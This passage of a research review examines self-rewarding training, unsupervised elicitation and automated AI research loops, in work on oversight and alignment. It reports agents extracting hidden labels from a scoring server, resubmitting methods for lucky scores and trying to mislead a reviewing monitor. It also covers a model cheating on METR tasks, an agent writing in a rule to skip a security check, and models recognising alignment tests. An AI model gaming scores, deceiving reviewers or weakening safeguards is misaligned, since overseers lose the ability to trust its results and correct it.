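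Increasing the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points when the labels were correct. The unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Keeping the labels fixed from the start prevented the collapse, as it did in the majority-vote experiments on DAPO, but did not produce the gains seen with correct labels. This would be expected if the unsupervised methods draw out knowledge the model already has, while larger labelled sets also teach it something new.

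Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. They also found that the TruthfulQA test leaks information about the true labels. Its rule against contradictions uses those labels to decide which answers must be marked alike, so one obviously false answer can reveal that the others are false too.

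In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on less convenient data. They included the less compute-intensive method of reusing predictions, but did not run ICM. In one experiment, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points.

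They also asked models to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. For nearly every method, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Political leaning is presumably more prominent to the model, and labels based on it can be just as consistent as labels based on truth. This is an alignment example of error coherence, in which mistakes with a common cause support one another.

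Canavan and colleagues found that the methods were also about as confident on value-laden political claims, which have no agreed answer, as on arithmetic. In another test, models learned to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones using a training set that was at least 99% safe. No unsupervised method ranked a safe command sequence above a malicious one in more than 75% of comparisons. A method trained on human labels for an unrelated task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. A few labels from an easy task can therefore help with a hard judgement, but not reliably.

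### Moral judgements and the values of groups

Two groups have applied ICM directly to values. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) compared ICM's labels with crowdsourced moral judgements. On everyday dilemmas in the ETHICS collection, ICM raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 86% and that of a small Mistral model from 67% to 96%. On questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, both models reached only about 60%, up from roughly chance.

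The ETHICS test covers the easier part of morality, because its creators discarded scenarios on which their annotators disagreed. It also relies mainly on English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain. High accuracy means that the model can reproduce a consensus it has read about many times, but it doesn't measure how the model would handle a new or disputed question.

Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced social bias. They tested 8,094 statements that a particular group has, or should have, a human right, and counted a failure whenever a model did not affirm one. Pretrained models failed on 11.97% of the statements, commercial chat models on 9.85% and ICM on 4.1%. This test unusually favours ICM. If the expected answer to every statement is "true", as the published examples suggest, labelling everything "true" gives a perfect score, and Wen and colleagues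 had identified giving the whole set one label as the method's characteristic failure. Some of the original "failures" may also have been accurate, since a group can lack a right in practice that it ought to have.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict what different groups of people believe. They put ICM's labels into the prompt as examples and left the model's weights unchanged. With Llama-3.1-70B, these examples were about as useful as correct ones. The model predicted the most common survey answer in different countries 71.7% of the time with ICM's labels and 71.2% with correct labels. For the answers of American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

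Mahbub and colleagues then changed some labels at random to produce sets as accurate as ICM's but less coherent. Prediction accuracy on both surveys fell by about eight points. Coherent examples steer a model more effectively than less coherent ones with the same number of errors. This would presumably also be true of bad examples.

The benefits varied across groups. Examples from ICM improved predictions for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and worsened predictions for Brazil. They also improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that groups that appear little in the pretraining data benefit least. They also found that human answers helped most on the questions where the model was least certain. Using the model's uncertainty to decide where human judgement is needed seems more promising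 than using it to replace that judgement.

### Models that grade their own writing

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses to a request, grades them in writing, and learns to prefer those with the highest grades. Meta-rewarding training also has the model grade its own grading, to train its judgement. This step checks one of the model's judgements against another, so it will not detect a preference that both share.

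Chen and colleagues rank a model's unaided assessment of itself lowest among evaluation signals. In their survey, researchers demonstrated stronger improvement with higher-ranked signals, and they state that self-rewarding loops "hack their own judges".

If a judge is biased towards long answers, a model's grades can rise without its answers improving. For example, if the judge adds one point for a real improvement and half a point for every extra hundred words, the model can earn 1.5 points by adding 300 words of padding. Padding is also easier to learn than good judgement.

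A bias towards high grades causes a different problem, because GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain between grades. If a judge gives four responses grades of 9.0, 9.0, 9.0 and 9.1, GRPO divides each grade's difference from the mean by the standard deviation. The last response therefore gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single correct answer among three wrong ones. A slight preference for a certain tone can then influence training as much as the difference between right and wrong.

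A study of literary translation described by Chen and colleagues, with nine models and seven language pairs, found evidence that models favour their own style when they revise text. Revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original. It moved each draft towards the revising model's usual way of writing instead of correcting the draft's errors. The study did not train models on their own grades, but such training would reward the same tendency repeatedly.

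The scores used to accept a system's updates can rise while its externally measured correctness falls, as in work cited by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. For open-ended writing, researchers often use another language model to measure quality. If that model also gives higher scores to long, confident answers, it will confirm the apparent improvement.

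### What a written constitution adds

A constitution is a written list of principles that a model uses to judge responses. Because people write the principles, the signal is partly grounded. Wen and colleagues suggest combining constitutions with ICM, which would label which response better follows each principle. A reward model would then be trained on those labels. They add that people would still need to check whether the model interprets each principle as intended.

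The text can contain information that no search inside the model could find. ICM could only guess on the poem task, but one sentence saying that poems about the sun are better would probably be enough to solve it. The model can already recognise the word "sun", and the sentence would supply the missing preference.

Vaguer principles leave more to the model's judgment. "Prefer the more honest response" leaves open whether a tactful omission is dishonest, so the model falls back on its existing habits. Even a clear instruction may have little effect. With the political statements, the prompt asked about factual accuracy, but most methods still produced labels that followed political leaning. Mahbub and colleagues argue that principles need concrete examples and note that Anthropic's original constitutional method already used some.

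A developer could measure how much grounding a constitution provides by reversing one principle at a time and counting how many of the model's verdicts change. If few change, the verdicts come mainly from the model's weights, and the constitution has little influence on training. The developer would need to repeat this test during training, because a policy that also acts as the judge could drift towards an interpretation of the constitution that its own answers satisfy. The constitution's fixed wording cannot prevent this drift by itself.

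### Safety drift in self-evolving agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Self-evolving agents use their experience to change their own weights, memory, tools or working procedures. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise this way without an attacker.

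Every model tested was less safe after training with Absolute Zero, in which a Python interpreter checks the answers. When the training was repeated for 200 steps, with tests every 10 steps, safety declined gradually throughout. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline in instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models under Absolute Zero and another self-training method. Most of the loss came in the first 200 of 500 steps, after which refusal rates levelled off.

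An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and record strategies for later use. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that evolved without changing their weights to paired agents that did not evolve.

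| Measurement | Before evolution, or without it | After evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*: refusal rate | 96–99% | 70–75% |
| *SEABench*: failures on 720 safety tests | 0% | 43.9% |
| *SEABench*: failures on all 3,435 candidate tests | 24.3% | 32.2% |

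The last two rows come from the same benchmark. The unevolved agents failed 833 of the 3,435 candidates but none of the 720 tests, so the 720 are evidently not a typical sample. The eight-point difference across all candidates is a better estimate of the overall effect. The rate on the 720 tests ranged from 18.8% to 70.0%, depending on the model and which part of the agent had evolved.

Absolute Zero's results are important because its reward is externally grounded in a code interpreter. The interpreter does not check whether the model still refuses to write malware, so a sound check on one ability does not protect another that training also affects.

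These experiments do not show that self-generated signals cause the decline in safety. Pu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety. Isolating the effect of self-training would require a comparison copy trained for equally long on programming tasks written by people. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) rules out practising harmful behaviour as the cause of any decline, because its household agents gather experience only from harmless tasks before being tested on harmful ones.

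Unsafe changes that an agent makes during self-improvement can persist after the tasks that prompted them are gone. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that could edit both a second agent and its own improvement procedure. The researchers included tasks that were easier to complete by skipping a security check on web connections, and the agent added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks.

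### Sharpening good and bad dispositions

Sharpening multiplies the odds of whichever response a model already favours, good or bad. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests 99% of the time. With the factor of 2.72 per round used earlier, three rounds would cut the share it complies with from 1% to 0.05%. But if the same model agrees with users' mistaken medical beliefs 60% of the time, three rounds would raise that to 97%. The model's confidence would rise in both cases, and the reward would not distinguish the improvement from the harm.

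Sharpening reinforces the responses a model already favours, so it should have raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% towards 100%. The rate fell instead, probably because the training tasks included few or no harmful requests and the updates from those tasks changed weights that refusals also depend on. Sharpening can preserve a tendency only if the training prompts elicit it.

On the optimistic reading, most failures of a well-trained assistant are occasional lapses from good habits that its own judgement can correct. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives this reading some theoretical support. It treats coherence as a form of regularisation, a preference that stops a model from fitting chance patterns in a small set of labels. It argues that the pretrained model is the best practical source of that preference, because it is the closest available approximation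 to the process that produced the training data. But that process is human writing, which includes flattery, prejudice and popular mistakes. The optimistic reading therefore holds only if the model already favours the intended behaviour on the prompts that matter and training does not change that.

On a pessimistic reading, this condition fails where alignment is most needed. People most want help from a model's own judgement on questions they cannot check, but on those questions they also cannot tell whether the model favours the right answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm, a problem that would extend to automated alignment researchers. Their experiments also leave out models that deliberately give misleading labels, and such a model could make its labels perfectly coherent.

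Researchers could test the two readings by giving models dispositions of known strength. They would fine-tune some copies of one model to flatter mistaken users in 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their answers, and others to admit uncertainty at the same rates. Each copy would then train on its own judgements, once with prompts that bring out the disposition and once without them. For comparison, some copies would train on random rewards and others on human labels. Throughout training, people would rate answers to a separate set of prompts, but researchers would not use those ratings to train the models or decide when to stop.

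If sharpening explains everything, flattery and admissions of uncertainty should each become more common in copies of the model that start out showing them more than 50% of the time, and less common in the others, as long as the prompts bring them out. If the optimistic reading is right, flattery should decline even in copies that start at 80%, because what the model learned in pretraining about good answers would outweigh the planted habit. If the pessimistic reading is right, flattery should persist or spread, and admissions of uncertainty should become rarer even in copies that start at 80%, especially when the training prompts never call for them. The runs would need to last well over a thousand steps to detect a late collapse.

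## What AI developers' own self-improvement loops rest on

AI developers already use their models to write code, run experiments and train other models. The experiments described so far usually isolated one reward, which made its effect easy to see. A company's development process combines many signals, and Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that outsiders can observe it only through what the company publishes. The published cases still usually show who proposes a change, who carries it out and what determines its score.

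In nearly all the papers Chen and colleagues surveyed, people still audit the results, so few of these loops are closed even in the looser sense of running without human review.

### Agents that study weak supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels training data for a stronger one. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

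The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chat responses. The score, called performance gap recovered, was

PGR = (a − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

where a is the student's accuracy, a₀ is the teacher's, and a₁ is the accuracy the student reaches with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would take the student to 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

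The agents proposed methods, wrote the code and trained the student. They then sent its predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a score. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, contains a confidence-based reward. Let p be the probability the student gives to response A being better when A comes first, and q the probability it gives to B being better when B comes first. For each unlabelled pair, the reward is

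(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) · |2p − 1|

This is high when the student is confident and the order of the responses does not affect its verdict. A student that always picks the first response with 95% confidence earns only 0.09. One that picks the same response in both orders with the same confidence earns 0.90, even if that response is the worse one.

The reward therefore blocks one shortcut but doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It could still be useful because the agents learned from the server's labels which methods worked. If the reward had made the student confidently wrong, the score would have fallen.

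Results outside the original task were mixed. The researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on data sets for checking mathematics and code. The best idea worked on both, but the other failed on code, where the student's untrained judgements were much weaker. They also tried one of the better methods on preference data for Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the 0.5-point improvement was within the noise.

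The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the mathematics data, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. For code, they wrote and ran tests to get the labels. They also extracted labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. With 1,000 test pairs, correcting one prediction raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, so an exact score reveals one label per change.

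None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The score was grounded in the correct labels, but that also let the agents use it to learn about them.

### Agents that repair alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) came closer to real alignment training. Teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures separately. These included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). For each attempt, an agent proposed a method, described it in writing before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes.

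A separate evaluator then tested the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, without showing the agents the test questions. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

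The best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would typically be about 8 points too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore also used a benchmark hidden from the agents. The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on that benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in Petri, an automated audit in which language models talk to the target model and grade its behaviour. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the results did not generalise.

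The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents tried around 150 methods for each failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that this is not a direct comparison. The result is better evidence for the value of repeated attempts than for the quality of any one idea.

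People chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules. It is less clear whether they also need to suggest research directions. Starting from a human idea did not help these agents, but in the weak-to-strong study, agents with different starting directions improved faster than agents without them. The agents without them soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training.

About three quarters of the methods trained the target model partly on text it had written. Self-generated data can evidently be useful when an outside score selects among the results.

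The score still depended partly on language models, however. Some benchmarks apply fixed rules, but in others a language model grades the answers. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 also had to approve the code that agents based on the same model wrote. After each run, another monitor searched for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases that monitor flagged.

These reviews confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. The true number could be higher, because a model that would accept an excuse when writing it may also accept it when reviewing.

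### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In a further experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than Sonnet 5. This is close to training a successor, although Sonnet 5 could not change the training method. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used roughly 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

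The comparison probably favours Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 searched for data that would improve the Petri score, and the 65% is the best score it found. The early version of Claude Opus 4.8 had also already received some alignment training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The grounding was also weaker than in their main experiment. People decided what the audit should cover, but language models conducted the conversations and judged the responses. If the grader and Sonnet 5 both misclassified one kind of evasive answer as tactful, the search could make such answers more common while the score improved. The researchers did guard against two known shortcuts by rejecting solutions that made the model more likely to recognise a test or refuse harmless requests.

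### Measures of how much of the work AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind these estimates.

A rater that consistently overstates Claude's role would inflate both figures, so a constant bias does not easily explain the increase. But the "leads" category has a cut-off, and if many tasks were just below it in February, a small change in Claude's role, or in how the rater interprets the category, could move them all above it. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the dates or the model's ratings.

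OpenAI also relies on its own measurements for its claim, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. Those successes include any human corrections, so they are weak evidence of what the agents could do alone.

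Kirgis and colleagues tested less clearly defined research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of work on a question they have already answered in their own way. But unlike the agents in the weak-to-strong study, these agents had no score to optimize, and they could run an experiment competently and still draw an unsound conclusion from it.

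| Case | Who proposes the work | Who carries it out | What determines the score | Does the score depend on anything outside the models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong study | Claude agents, with starting directions | The same agents | Stored labels | Yes |
| Ten alignment failures | Claude agents | The same agents | Public benchmarks | Partly: fixed rules grade some and models grade others |
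| Sonnet 5 training Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 writes the data; the training method is fixed | Petri audit | Only through its human design |
| Anthropic's index | Staff and Claude | Staff and Claude | Ratings by Anthropic's models | The ratings do not, though the work itself meets outside checks |
| OpenAI's research intern | OpenAI's staff | Agents, often with human help | OpenAI's measurements | Yes, including human intervention, but inside one company |
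| Kirgis and colleagues | The papers' authors posed the questions | Claude agents | The papers' authors | Yes |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

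Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's methods, and 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

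METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. According to Lorica, it tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the effects are additive, then without that assistance Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The two figures could be consistent. If half of a process became 12 times as fast and the other half stayed the same, the whole would be only 1.85 times as fast. But METR (2026) gives reasons to distrust such self-reports. In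 its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

Output counts also need careful interpretation. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. In a simple model where output grows by a factor of 8ˢ and s is coding's share of research, output doubles if that share is one third. The inference also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Passing tests would not establish this, because maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests, according to a March 2026 finding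 included in METR's *Notes*.

METR's assessment is good evidence that AI can speed up its own development. Most of the current effect comes from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade. The assessment may therefore be least informative about work that is hard to check.

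Outsiders cannot fully check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely too much on METR's judgement. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for this work but receives access and tokens from AI companies.

Even less evidence is available for the rest of the industry. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much research AI companies have automated or how much improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. They also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

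### A check that a model can exploit

The result of an outside check can depend heavily on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, but over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

The two estimates for the same model differ by a factor of about 24. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Suppose a model completes half of all 11-hour tasks honestly and cheats on another 30%. Counting the cheating as success raises its success rate on those tasks to 80%, so the curve does not fall to 50% until the tasks are much longer. METR said in May 2026 that it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 270-hour figure is not a usable estimate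 of ability.

The tasks and their scoring programs came from outside the model, so they would meet the definition of external grounding. But the programs accepted some solutions that METR did not consider legitimate, and someone had to examine how the model had reached them. If a developer had used the programs' scores as a training reward, the model would have learned to cheat more often.

### What carries over from small models

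None of these cases reproduces the conditions under which small models collapsed, where each update changed the policy that would also compute the next reward. The Claude agents kept the same weights throughout a study and learned from earlier attempts through shared notes and a leaderboard. The models they trained played no part in scoring. A bad method could ruin one attempt without changing the agent that proposed the next one or the labels used to score it.

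Developers' loops also include many outside checks. Programs crash, benchmarks have known answers, and people decide which results to pursue. The small-model collapses are therefore poor evidence that current development will stall or reverse. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

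Developers' loops do share one weakness with confidence-based self-rewards, because a judge that has the same errors as the model it judges is likely to miss them. Suppose an audit misses 10% of a model's faults, and three successive generations go through one audit each. Only 0.1% of the original faults survive all three audits if the audits miss faults independently, but 10% survive if they have the same blind spots. A model may also write the training data or grade the answers for the next generation, which could spread its faults further.

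In the studies with Claude agents, grounding already gets weaker as the work gets closer to training a successor. The weak-to-strong study was scored against stored labels, the ten alignment failures were scored by a mixture of rules and model judgements, and models both conducted and graded the audit of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose Petri for the audit because current models work as agents, whose failures can be more dangerous than a wrong answer on a benchmark, but this more realistic test was also harder to ground.

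They expect this to affect alignment more than ability. Some failures may appear only during agentic work lasting days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. New or rare failures may have no benchmark. Ability is easier to measure, so it could improve faster than alignment even if AI speeds up research on both.

### Outside evaluators and safety cases

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let third-party evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. METR's assessment was a separate project, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the assessment illustrates the value of the idea. He argues that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture and can better draw attention to problems.

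METR's experience supports him. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen both a private and the public version of the report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", in a comment in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

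Relying on embedded evaluators is open to objection because the company controls their access and may control what they publish. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate. That may be a sound reason for secrecy, but the public still sees the conclusion and little of the evidence. If the redacted material were shared with a second group of evaluators, they could check the work without the material being published.

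An eleven-week assessment can also easily fall a model behind. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Permanent evaluators would avoid some of this delay, but they might become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day. Unless they have the authority to delay a training run or a release, the company can disregard their findings.

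A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would have to make this argument before starting a training run and update it as the model changed. Anthropic's risk reports are a partial precedent because they present an argument about risk that others can examine. METR reviewed the February report and found that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

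One objection is that a developer cannot have direct evidence about a model it has not yet trained, so a safety case for training must state in advance which measurements would stop the run. Another objection is that the developer writes the case and often supplies the evidence, perhaps with help from the model in question. Tests of that model may also be misleading. METR's notes describe work by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, who found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

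Outside evaluators and safety cases could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A safety case would give evaluators specific claims to test, and evaluators could gather evidence that the developer had not selected. Evaluators could also train a few models with known faults, mix them in with ordinary ones, and count how many faults the developer's audit misses. RAND's paper adds a security reason for independent access. An attacker who compromised an internal research agent could subtly influence later models, and if that agent could also edit the monitor, the monitor might not reveal the influence.

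### Which parts of a successor's training can use internal signals

A plan to train a successor model must include tasks, rewards, an evaluation and a deployment decision. Internal signals are more useful for some of these than for others. The limits below are judgements based mainly on experiments with small models, and no experiment has established how long a frontier model can safely train on internal signals.

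| Part of the plan | Can it run on internal signals? | For how long? | What outside check does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Partly. A model can generate practice questions and vary their difficulty. | A few rounds in published loops, or until new questions stop adding variety | Fresh problems, documents or experimental results, and people to decide which goals matter |
| Rewards for short, checkable answers | Yes, as a temporary aid. Votes are safer than raw confidence. | Short runs only, since small models have failed after tens to hundreds of steps | Labelled problems to decide when to stop, then programs, proof checkers or answer keys for longer training |
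| Rewards for advice, honesty and values | Only to draw out judgements the model already makes well | Unknown. Labels should be fixed before training and renewed only after people inspect them. | Human ratings, including disputed and unfamiliar cases, and tests of old safeguards after training on other tasks |
| Evaluation | For screening. A model can search for faults and rank candidates. | Until the successor, the judge or the tasks change, when its accuracy needs measuring again | Hidden tests, planted faults, judges from other model families, and people who read how the successor reached its results |
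| Decision to deploy | No. A model's confidence in itself or its successor cannot justify release. | Not applicable | A safety case with stopping conditions set in advance, and outside evaluators with access to the evidence and authority to delay release |
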